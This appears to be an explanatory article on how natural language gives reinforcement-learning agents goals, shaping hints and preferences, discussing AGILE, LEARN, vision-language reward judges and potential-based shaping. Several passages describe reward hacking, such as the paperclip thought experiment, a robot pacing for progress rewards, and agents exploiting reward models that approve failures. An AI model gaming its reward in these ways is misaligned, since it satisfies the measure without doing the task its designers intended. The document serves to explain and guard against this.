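# Natural language as a way to give agents goals, guidance and preferences

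## Agents, rewards and three uses of a sentence

People can use ordinary language to direct an artificial agent, which is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do. The most familiar use is goal specification, in which a person tells the agent what to achieve. In reward shaping, a person gives hints that help an agent already learning a task to learn it faster. People also often reveal what they like when they speak, and in preference learning the agent uses this information when it later has to choose on their behalf. One sentence can serve more than one of these uses, but each use applies language at a different point in the agent's training and can fail in a different way.

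The common vocabulary for using natural language to give agents goals, guidance and preferences comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### An agent in a room

A small robot, the agent in this example, is in a room with a tiled floor and one door. The state is the tile the robot is standing on and whether the door is open or shut. The robot's actions are to step north, south, east or west, or to push the door. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, such as "step towards the door, and push it when next to it". A reward function gives a number to what the agent does or brings about, such as 1 when the robot leaves through the door and 0 for everything else. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

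Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This assumption is convenient because a policy then needs only the current state as input.

The total needs one refinement. Designers usually want sooner rewards to count for more, and the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, fixes how much more. The return from a given moment is

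G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 at the end of 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and at the end of 17 steps only 0.84. So a robot that walks straight to the door scores a little better than one that wanders, though nobody wrote a rule against wandering. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and to a robot in the middle of the room every direction scores the same. A rule of thumb from Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly matter, which for γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps. Chance may also play a part (a wheel slips, someone moves a chair), so the best policy is the one with the highest return on average.

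The designer has to express everything they want through that one stream of numbers. The "reward hypothesis", which Murphy traces to Richard Sutton, is the claim that any goal or purpose amounts to making the sum of some stream of rewards large. Whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal, and even if it is, someone still has to find the right rewards.

### Why rewards are hard to write

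For the robot and the door, the reward function is a line of code, but most tasks are more complicated. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a standard simulated walker, whose designers combined a reward for staying up, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort. The designers had to decide how much weight to give each part. Designers mostly make such choices by trial and error, and as Roy points out, each trial requires retraining the agent to see what it does.

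A worse problem than the labour is that the designer writes the reward with certain situations in mind, but the agent encounters others as it explores. Reward hacking occurs when the agent finds a way to score well that the designer never intended. The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a designer rewards an agent for every paperclip it makes, and the agent converts the whole world into a paperclip factory because the designer forgot to list the things it must not do.

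One way to avoid much of this is to reward only the finished task and give zero otherwise. This is called a sparse reward, and *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) describes it as a common choice because of its simplicity. But the agent learns slowly, because until it first succeeds, every attempt earns the same zero, however close it came. This hardly matters in an open room, where many paths lead to the door and an agent moving at random will find one. But if obstacles leave only one safe sequence of 15 steps, a robot that picks each step at random from four directions will find it about once in 4¹⁵ attempts, or once in a billion.

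Rewarding the agent for progress as well is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the danger of reward hacking. If the designer rewards the robot for each step toward the door and doesn't penalize steps away from it, the robot can earn more by pacing back and forth than by leaving. Roy cites a 1998 report of this kind of failure, in which the rewards for progress made going in circles worthwhile.

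Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to do some of this work. Roy describes systems in which a model translates a description of the desired behaviour into reward code, and Yu and colleagues describe others in which a model trained on images and text scores how well a scene matches a description. This saves a lot of effort, but a person still has to check that the reward matches what they meant.

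### Working backwards from behaviour

A designer who can't write down the reward may still be able to demonstrate the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Stuart Russell introduced in 1998, is the task of inferring a reward function from the actions of someone assumed to act well according to that function. The same room illustrates the main difficulty.

A person crosses the floor and stops at the door. They may want to leave, to reach the light switch beside the door, or to get away from a hot radiator on the far side of the room. Each goal corresponds to a different reward function, and the same walk is optimal under all of them. It is also optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere, because then every behaviour is equally good. Yu and colleagues therefore call the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour "inherently ill-posed". Watching the person start from other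 tiles would count against the radiator explanation, but no amount of watching can rule out the all-zero reward.

So every method has to add an assumption that picks among the candidates. One family looks for the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out zero at once. Another, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose better paths more often without always choosing the best:

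P(path) ∝ exp(sum of rewards along the path)

A path with one more unit of reward is then about 2.7 times as likely. If the reward were zero everywhere, all paths would be equally likely, so seeing a person head straight for the door ten times in a row is strong evidence that some paths have more reward than others. But if the observer only ever sees the person walk up to both the door and the light switch next to it, neither assumption lets the observer work out which one the person wants. A remark like "it's dark in here" would indicate that it's the switch.

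### One choice from a menu

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees a set of options, picks one and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the options it sees next. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. Murphy mentions choosing which advertisement to put on a web page and which treatment to give a patient. Because each decision is a single step, the agent does not need to plan and only has to learn how much each option is worth.

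Booking a flight for someone fits this mould, and Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, treat it so. They describe each flight by a list of features, such as airline and price, and each user by a list of preference weights, numbers saying how much that person values each feature. The reward for a flight is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

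r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

with φ for the features and θ for the weights.

A small invented example shows that the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning remains. Suppose a menu has one expensive JetBlue flight and two cheap flights on other airlines, and the only features are "is JetBlue" and "is expensive", each 1 or 0. The user picks JetBlue. At least three sets of weights explain that choice, and they can predict different choices on a different menu.

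| Weight on JetBlue | Weight on expensive | Score of the chosen flight | Score of each cheap rival | Next menu: a cheap or an expensive JetBlue flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No preference |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Expensive |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Cheap |

An agent that only has to book today's flight can ignore all this. An agent that will book next month's flight unaided cannot.

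### Three sentences

In goal specification, a sentence defines the agent's task by determining which outcomes count as success. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to rearrange blocks on a small grid, following instructions such as "Build an L-like shape from red blocks". A goal state is a state of the world that satisfies the instruction. This instruction has many, because the L can lie anywhere on the grid and point in any direction, and the position of any blue blocks is irrelevant. A hand-written reward function would have to recognise all of these arrangements, and do the same for every other instruction a user might give. Bahdanau and colleagues instead used a reward model, a learned function that supplies the rewards.

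"Jump over the skull while going to the left" comes from the work of Goyal and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with ladders, keys and enemies. The task already has a reward that doesn't depend on the sentence: 1 for reaching a particular spot, and 0 otherwise. The sentence provides small extra rewards along the way. Adding intermediate rewards so that an agent learns a task faster is called reward shaping. With enough time and luck, an agent could learn the task without these extra rewards.

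Lin and colleagues open their paper with the example "I'd like the JetBlue flight." As an instruction, the sentence picks out one flight from the available options. It is also evidence of what the speaker values, because they could have asked for "the expensive flight" and didn't. Preference learning means inferring what a person values from what they say or choose, so as to act well in new situations. The agent must infer a reward function that the user already has but has only partly described.

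The three uses differ in where the reward comes from. In the block task, the words define it. In the game, the designer has already written it, and the words add to it. In flight booking, the reward is the user's, and the words are evidence about it. The designer has to decide which case applies, because the grammar of a sentence doesn't determine it. "Go to the door" could be the whole task, or a hint for a robot whose actual task is to leave the building. A robot that treats the hint as the goal may stop at the door. A booking agent that treats a one-off request as a lasting preference may keep buying JetBlue tickets on later trips.

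### From SHRDLU to the 2019 survey

Around 1970 Terry Winograd built SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English commands and answered questions about what it had done. Winograd wrote the rules connecting words to blocks and movements by hand, so the program worked well only in its small simulated world. Bahdanau and colleagues named their grid world GridLU after SHRDLU. Later researchers built interpreters that translated commands, often route directions, into a formal language that a machine could execute, and some of these interpreters learned part of the translation from examples. In 2004 Gregory Kuhlmann, Peter Stone, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik used natural language to give advice to a reinforcement learner in simulated RoboCup soccer. Mooney was also one of the three researchers on the skull experiment. By the late 2010s the usual method was to feed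 both the sentence and the scene into a neural network and train it to connect them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) divides this work by whether the agent could do the task without language. In language-conditional tasks it could not, because language is part of the problem, as when an instruction sets the goal. In language-assisted tasks language only helps, as when an agent draws on the manual of a strategy game. Block-building is language-conditional. Reward shaping is harder to place. The survey discusses it alongside instructions but adds that it is closer to language-assisted learning, since the environment supplies some reward of its own. The flight task, which came three years later, has features of both categories, because the agent needs the sentence to book today's flight and then uses it as evidence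 for choosing from later menus that come without a sentence. Comparisons between such experiments need care because most of the work the survey covers used synthetic language, which a program generates from templates and a small vocabulary. The block commands are synthetic, whereas people typed the game instructions and the flight requests in their own words, misspellings included.

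## Words that state the goal, as in block construction

Someone who asks for an L made from red blocks usually cares about the finished shape, not about which block the agent picks up first. Stating the goal leaves the agent free to reach it in a way the speaker never thought of. The speaker needs to recognise an L but doesn't need to know how to control the agent, which helps the many people who could never program a robot. The goal also stays the same when circumstances change, whereas a memorised sequence of moves is useless if one block turns out to be stuck to the floor.

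The catch is that something has to check whether the agent has succeeded, millions of times over, while the agent trains.

### Why the checker is hard to write

GridLU, a block world that Bahdanau and colleagues built, is a five-by-five grid where an agent can walk around, pick up blocks and drop them elsewhere. The blocks come in three shapes and three colours. With four red blocks and four blue ones, more than 14 million states satisfy the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The red L fits into the grid in 96 ways, counting rotations and mirror images, the blue blocks can lie in the remaining 21 cells in 5,985 ways, and the agent can stand in any of the 25 cells.

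A programmer could still write this checker by having it ignore everything that isn't red and compare what is left with the 96 patterns. But the programmer would also have to decide what the words mean, such as whether a mirror-image L counts as an L. Even a plain spatial word like "above" is ambiguous, because a block in the top right corner may or may not count as above one in the bottom left. For the one task where they did write a checker, Bahdanau and colleagues took "above" to mean immediately above, and they admit that the choice was arbitrary. A checker for unrestricted English would amount to a program that understands English.

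### Learning to recognise success

An alternative, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trains two neural networks together, a policy and a reward model D. D takes an instruction c and an image s of the grid, and outputs the estimated probability that s is a goal state for c. The designer supplies a fixed collection of instructions, each paired with an example of a goal state, but nobody has to demonstrate how to reach it. In these experiments a program generated the examples, but people could label pictures instead.

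Training then repeats four steps.

1. The agent receives an instruction and acts on it for a few dozen moves.
2. The program stores the states the agent passes through, together with the instruction.
3. The reward model practises on a mixed batch. Half are example goal states, labelled "goal", and half are the agent's own states, labelled "not goal".
4. The policy practises too, earning 1 at each step where D is above 0.5 and 0 at every other step.

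The reward model adjusts itself to make this loss small:

L = average over the agent's states of [−log(1 − D(c, s))] + average over the example goal states of [−log D(c, g)]

Here g is an example goal state. The second term is about 0.1 if D outputs 0.9 for g, and about 2.3 if D outputs 0.1. The first term works the same way for the agent's states, except that it penalizes high outputs.

The policy adjusts itself to make this quantity large:

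R = average of [r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + …] + αH, where r̂ₜ = 1 if D(c, sₜ) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

This is the ordinary discounted return, with the reward model's output in place of a designer's reward. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, and α is a small weight (0.01) that discourages the agent from settling on one behavior too early. Because the agent is rewarded at every step it spends in a goal state, it does best by reaching one soon and staying there.

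"Adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks. The agent is rewarded for reaching any state that D misclassifies as a goal, but the program then stores that state as a "not goal" example, so D can learn to reject it. A fixed reward function lacks this protection against reward hacking because it doesn't learn from such examples.

### When the agent's successes count against it

The scheme has a problem once the agent becomes good at the task. Step 3 labels all of the agent's states "not goal", including the perfect Ls. If the agent's states come to look just like the examples, the reward model is trained on the same pictures equally often under opposite labels, and the output that minimises its loss is exactly 0.5. That isn't above the threshold, so the agent stops getting reward for doing the task correctly, and its behaviour gets worse.

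Bahdanau and colleagues deal with these false negatives by ranking the agent's states by D's output, discarding the top 75% because they may be successes, and using the remaining quarter as "not goal" examples. They found this proportion by trial and recommend tuning it for each task. Learning stayed stable with a quarter of the states, whereas with more it started faster but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

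Throwing out the top of the ranking also removes some of the states that are most important for D to learn to reject, because a state that closely resembles the goal without meeting it gets a high score too. This did little harm on the spatial task described below, where the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. False positives were at 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, but the researchers suspect that this even helped, since rewarding near misses gives an agent an easier start than rewarding only full success.

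### What the agent learned

The first test used 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. This was the task with a hand-written checker, so the researchers could compare AGILE with training on the true reward. The AGILE agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9% when it was also trained to predict rewards, but without that extra training it learned more slowly than AGILE. AGILE needed a lot of examples. With 8,000 it succeeded about 60% of the time, and its best results took around 130,000.

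The researchers also held out 10% of the instructions and trained on the rest. Success was as high on the held-out instructions as on the others. This is the study's best evidence that a learned judge can cover instructions for which nobody supplied examples, but the evidence is narrow. The whole language has three colour words, three shape words, five relations and a word for the agent, so a held-out instruction is a new combination of familiar parts. The main network also had the grammar built in, with one module per word, connected according to the structure of the instruction. And a few of the held-out instructions may have had equivalents in the training set, because some instructions describe the same arrangement (the agent being east of a square is the same as the square being west of the agent).

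The second test was closer to the method's purpose, because nobody wrote a program to check whether the agent had succeeded. The 36 instructions covered nine arrangements, each with either no colour specified or one of three colours. Together they have about 390 million goal states, and AGILE trained on 100,000 of them. The researchers trained ten agents, picked the one that did best according to its own reward model, and judged 200 of its attempts by eye. It had built the right arrangement in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time when there were only four blocks on the grid, but 24% of the time when four more blocks of another colour were in the way. In the crowded cases it tended to start on the right shape and then get stuck behind the other blocks. It seems to have understood those instructions but failed to carry them out, though the success rate alone can't confirm this.

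A third test did try to separate knowing what counts as success from knowing how to achieve it. After training on the spatial task, the researchers made red squares immovable, so an agent told to put a red square above a blue circle now had to bring the circle to the square. Success on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and let the policy practise in the changed world without new examples, and success rose to 69.3%. The knowledge of what counts as success was therefore still usable after the knowledge of how to achieve it had gone out of date. However, the agent recovered only 17 of the 46 points it had lost, and the test was an easy one for the reward model, since a finished arrangement looks the same whether or not the square can move.

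The "sentences" were mostly formal strings rather than human language. The agent's instruction for the red circle and blue square was `NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))`. A more general network, which processed the string as a sequence of symbols without the built-in grammar, still reached 97.5% on the spatial task. That is encouraging, but the strings contained no synonyms, misspellings or vague requests.

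### People who teach the system their own words

Two other block-building systems took instructions from real people. One is SHRDLURN, a game described in *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016). The player sees a row of stacked blocks and a target arrangement that is hidden from the computer, then types whatever they like. The computer starts with no knowledge of any language, so it shows a ranked list of possible results, and the player scrolls down to the one they meant. That choice moves the blocks and also trains the computer.

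One hundred paid players typed about 10,000 utterances. Most used English, one used Polish and a few invented their own notations. Twenty-two players never taught the computer a language and finished mostly by scrolling through its guesses. The computer's first guess was right 48.6% of the time for the ten most successful players and 33.3% of the time across all 100.

The researchers improved on this with a pragmatic listener, a model that interprets an utterance by inferring what goal would lead a speaker to choose it. Suppose the computer has learned one phrase, "remove red", and the player types "remove cyan". The basic model has linked "remove" to taking away red blocks, so in the researchers' worked example it gives that action a probability of 0.6, against 0.2 for taking away cyan ones. But a player who wanted the red blocks gone would probably have typed "remove red" again. Taking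 this into account lowers the probability for red to 0.24 and raises the one for cyan to 0.38, so the model picks cyan. In the game, accuracy rose to 52.8% for the top ten players but barely changed for the whole group, since the reasoning only works if the speaker is consistent.

In SHRDLURN, players who described the finished arrangement, with phrases such as "red orange red", did badly. The computer could only add and remove blocks, so it had nothing to connect such a phrase to. Words can state a goal only to a system that has some way of representing goals, and AGILE's reward model provides one.

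Picking from a list also stops working as the possibilities multiply. A box of 3 by 3 by 4 cells, with ten colours to choose from, allows roughly 10³⁶ results. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) presents Voxelurn, a successor system for building such three-dimensional structures. Because there are so many possibilities, Voxelurn starts with a small programming language and lets users define new phrases in terms of old ones. For example, "add palm tree" is defined as making a brown trunk of height 3, going to the top of the tree and adding leaves. Each of these steps is defined in turn, until everything is in the original language ("repeat 3 [add brown top]"). Once someone has defined "add red top times 3", the system can also handle the phrase with other colours, directions and numbers.

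Over three days, 42 people built 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, which all of them could use. Of the last 10,000 utterances they accepted, 85.9% used the taught phrases. Some definitions generalised wrongly, such as one for a "3 tall 9 wide white tower", where the numbers didn't match those in the steps that defined it.

Voxelurn defines "palm tree" by the steps for building one. It can repeat those steps, but it can't tell whether a tree built another way is a palm tree, whereas an AGILE-style reward model is meant to recognize one however it was built. The advantage of Voxelurn's approach is that the user decides exactly what a phrase does. In both systems a person also approves each result, which is a better test of success than any learned model, but nobody could do this over the 500 million steps of training on AGILE's spatial task.

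### Ready-made judges

AGILE had to learn the meaning of every word from its own examples. Since then, researchers have found a shortcut in vision-language models, which have already learned to connect pictures with words from huge collections of captioned images. CLIP, an early and widely used one, turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, so that matching pairs point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the match itself as the reward:

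R(s) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u represents the sentence and v the image of the current state. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Researchers trained a simulated humanoid to kneel using the single sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" and no examples of kneeling. It learned five of the eight poses they tried, including the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate on each, as judged by one of the researchers. It succeeded 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers think crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing for the vision-language model CLIP to distinguish them, and that the robot's round feet may make balancing on one leg impossible.

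The method was also fragile. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced an agent that could kneel. Even with that model, the success rate was 36% in the simulator's standard graphics, 91% after the researchers made the colours more realistic, and 100% after they also moved the camera. All of these changes affected whether the reward model could recognise kneeling, even though the meaning of the word stayed the same.

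Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, came closer to AGILE's design. They compared the image with the goal sentence and with sentences for other tasks, turned the result into a probability, and gave a reward of 1 if it exceeded a threshold. Unlike AGILE's reward model, theirs stayed frozen, so it could not learn from states it wrongly rewarded. They saw no reward hacking within their training budget, although the model's rewards never fully matched the true ones. For the task of opening an app on a phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" gave better results than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which are rarely commands. Someone using CLIP this way therefore has to describe the finished state, even if a command would be more natural.

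Newer models can answer questions, so a designer can ask one whether an agent reached its goal. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Flamingo on human verdicts about agents in a simulated house, with questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. Flamingo scored 83.4% on new attempts at familiar tasks, and 85.0% when new agents attempted them. Human raters, who sometimes disagree with each other, score about 88%. On unfamiliar tasks, with words such as "hit" that never appeared in training, Flamingo scored 59.3% and a purpose-built detector scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. These unfamiliar tasks are a much harder test than AGILE's held-out instructions,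 and a more important one for the idea that a person can state any goal they like.

Asking a model for more than a yes or no can help. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked a model what percentage of a task was complete in each frame of a video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whatever the robot had done, so they shuffled the frames to make it rely on what each one showed. On simulated tasks for two-armed robots, this method detected success with 71% accuracy, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded.

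### How often robot judges are wrong

Training a judge for real robots requires examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. AGILE got its failures from the agent, while Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made them by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They also made failures by cutting successful videos short. Without such examples, a judge can learn to approve any competent-looking video whatever the instruction, a problem related to that of robots ignoring their instructions.

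Their models score each attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). On 2,831 attempts that people had checked, one of their models was the most accurate of the 22 tested, with an average error of 0.665 points. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, by 0.906. To find out whether these seemingly small differences matter, the researchers trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from different sources and tested each result in 20 trials.

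| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% is only two attempts. But after training with one judge, the robot moved the monkey half the time, while after training with another, whose average error differed by a quarter of a point, it had learned almost nothing.

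A reward model that approves a failed attempt trains the robot to repeat it, whereas one that misses a success only wastes a good attempt. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a reward model asked for a plain yes or no approved too many failures, so its method counts an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.85 for a similar reason. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.) AGILE could use a threshold of 0.5 because its reward model kept learning from the agent's latest states.

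Published accuracies vary widely with the test. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for an openly available judge on 268 new attempts by a single model of robot arm. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 other judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, with different robots, cameras and tasks. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. It dates from 2025, so current models may do better. The judges built specially to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. The RoboReward model, which ranks first on its own benchmark, scored 62%. Designers should therefore expect accuracy closer to the FailBench figures on a new robot until they have tested the judge there.

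The judges' accuracy depended more on what the camera could show than on the type of robot or task. They did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved from one place to another. When it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, their accuracy was close to chance, and none scored above 60% on assembly tasks of this kind. In doubtful cases they tended to answer "success". Longer reasoning didn't fix this, although cropping the video to the relevant part raised Gemini's average by about two points. The instruction to insert a peg is clear, but a peg that stops just short of its place can look much like one that is all the way in, and the judges had only the images, even though four of the 14 sources had also recorded force or sound.

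## Words that guide learning, as in an obstacle course

If a judge scores a half-inserted peg as a finished job, the robot learns to stop halfway. A designer can avoid depending on such judges by taking the success signal from the environment and using the sentence only as a hint about how to succeed.

Verbal hints suit tasks where success is easy to check but hard to achieve by chance. Someone who has watched an obstacle course for a minute can say "jump over the skull" without knowing how to program a reward. The hint can be vague or misspelt, because the agent will eventually learn from the environment whether it helped. If the designer structures the reward for following hints in a particular way, a wrong hint can waste training time but can't change what counts as success.

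### Paying for each completed instruction

Montezuma's Revenge became a standard test for this idea because its rewards are rare. To earn the first one, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross the room and climb again to pick up a key. Falling or touching a skull along the way is fatal. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) trained a standard agent on the game for 72 hours, and it still scored 0.

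They then gave an agent a list of instructions, such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Get the key". A neural network, trained on 15,000 frames from their own playthroughs, judged whether the last two frames showed that the agent had completed the current instruction. If so, the agent got a small extra reward and moved on to the next instruction. After 10 million frames, the agent scored 500, while the best published score they could find for that amount of training was 76. After 60 million, it scored 3,500, against 2,500 for the leader on a public scoreboard. The other agents had no instructions, so the comparison was uneven. Agents could also make progress without language. One that earned bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations had scored 6,600 after 100 million frames.

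An earlier test by Kaplan and colleagues shows the risk in such bonuses. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They wrote a program that rewarded the agent whenever the paddle was under the ball and penalised it for losing a life. Early on, the agent scored more than three times as much as one without these extras. Later the two scored about the same, and by the end of training the agent with the extras did worse. They think this is partly because staying under the ball is a poor strategy once the ball moves faster than the paddle, yet the program kept rewarding it.

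### Turning a sentence into a potential

LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), the system behind the skull example, gives its bonuses differently. Goyal and colleagues first collected examples of how people describe play. They cut 20 recordings of human games into 2,708 three-second clips and asked crowd workers what they would tell a friend to get them to play that way. After discarding careless answers, they had 6,870 descriptions, including "climbling down the ladder" and less informative ones such as "wait".

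LEARN represents behaviour as the share of time the agent spends on each of the game's 18 actions, and doesn't use the screen image. If the agent moves left for 60 steps out of 100, jumps left for 20 and does nothing for 20, the list of shares contains 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and fifteen zeros. A neural network takes this list and a sentence and predicts whether they are related. It is trained on related examples, which pair the actions in a clip with a description of that clip, and on unrelated examples, which pair the actions with a description of something else or pair a description with random action shares.

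The network outputs a probability for "related" and one for "unrelated", which add up to 1. The potential, a score for the agent's situation, is the difference between them:

Φ(f) = P(related) − P(unrelated)

It runs from −1 to 1. If the network gives "related" a probability of 0.8, the potential is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bonus at each step is the discounted new potential minus the old one:

bonus = γΦ(new f) − Φ(old f)

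With γ = 0.99, a rise in potential from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394. The fall back to 0.2 gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.402. So an agent can't gain reward by going back and forth, unlike the robot pacing in front of the door.

During training, the agent's list covers everything it has done since the start of the attempt. An extra jump changes the shares noticeably at step 10 but hardly at all at step 1,000, so most of the guidance is likely to come early in the attempt.

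### Why the best policy stays the same

The form of the bonus comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who proved that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. The proof rests on a cancellation. Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ for the potential one step later, and so on. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

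Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials remain. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀, whatever route the agent took. For example, the agent that went from 0.2 to 0.6 and back collects 0.394 − 0.99 × 0.402 = −0.004 in all, exactly what it would have collected by staying at 0.2 for two steps.

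The starting potential Φ₀ doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so subtracting it lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. If the other term, γᵀΦ_T, disappears, the ranking of policies stays the same, including which is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any bonus that isn't a difference of potentials changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can't safely use one. Some designers want an added reward to change the best policy, but then the words change what the agent should learn to do, instead of only helping it learn.

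If the task never ends, the discount shrinks γᵀΦ_T toward zero (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004). If the task does end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero to make the term disappear, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.

Suppose the designer forgets to set final potentials to zero. An agent that dies on its tenth step, in a state with a potential of 0.9, keeps 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that reaches the goal on its hundredth step gets 0.37 for the goal after discounting, and at most another 0.37 from the final potential, so dying early is the better policy. With final potentials set to zero, the first agent gets nothing and the second still gets 0.37 for the goal. Goyal and colleagues don't mention this rule, so strictly speaking their guarantee depends on how their program handled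 the last step.

The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state, but LEARN's potential depends on what the agent did earlier. Two agents can stand on the same ledge with different potentials because one of them jumped more on the way. Goyal and colleagues therefore define a larger state that combines the game's state with a count of each action so far. The counts don't affect the ladders, the skulls or the reward for reaching the goal, so a policy that was best in the original game is still best in the enlarged one. The potential depends only on this larger state, so the theorem applies.

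### A guarantee about the destination, not the speed

This doesn't mean the agent will learn faster. The theorem compares finished policies, and an agent in training may be far from any of them.

Many agents learn by estimating the return from each action in each state and correcting those estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for such an agent, receiving the bonuses has the same effect on learning as starting with the potentials built into its first estimates. A hint therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if the hint is bad.

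Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, that the ideal potential, or first guess, for a state is the highest return an agent could get from there. With that potential, the reward and bonus for a best action average zero, and for any worse action they average less than zero. The agent would then only have to look one step ahead, but a designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task.

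Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, tried four potentials on a tiny problem with three states. The best policy stayed the same even when the potentials were 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward. But the researchers warn that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from the places where it would find the reward. Because training time is limited, a bad enough potential can leave the agent with a poor policy even though the theorem holds.

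### What LEARN's hints were worth

Goyal and colleagues tested whether real hints speed up learning, using 15 tasks set in rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Each task had a fixed start, a fixed goal and a sparse reward. Three people described the route for each task, and the researchers trained ten agents on each description for 500,000 steps. For comparison, they trained ten more agents per task without language.

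The agents with hints completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for the agents without hints. That is 69% more, although the paper reports 60%. The agents with hints needed about 358,000 steps to complete as many episodes as the others did in 500,000.

The averages depend heavily on the easy tasks, where an agent can succeed thousands of times. According to Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, hints raised the number of successful episodes in one task, climbing down a ladder, from about 6,000 to almost 12,000. This task alone would account for well over half of the average gain, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. Agents learned significantly faster with hints in 11 tasks, slower in one, and at about the same speed in three. When the researchers stopped training and tested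 the final policies, the agents with hints did significantly better in eight tasks and no worse in the other seven. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, since the agents without hints had not found the best policy yet.

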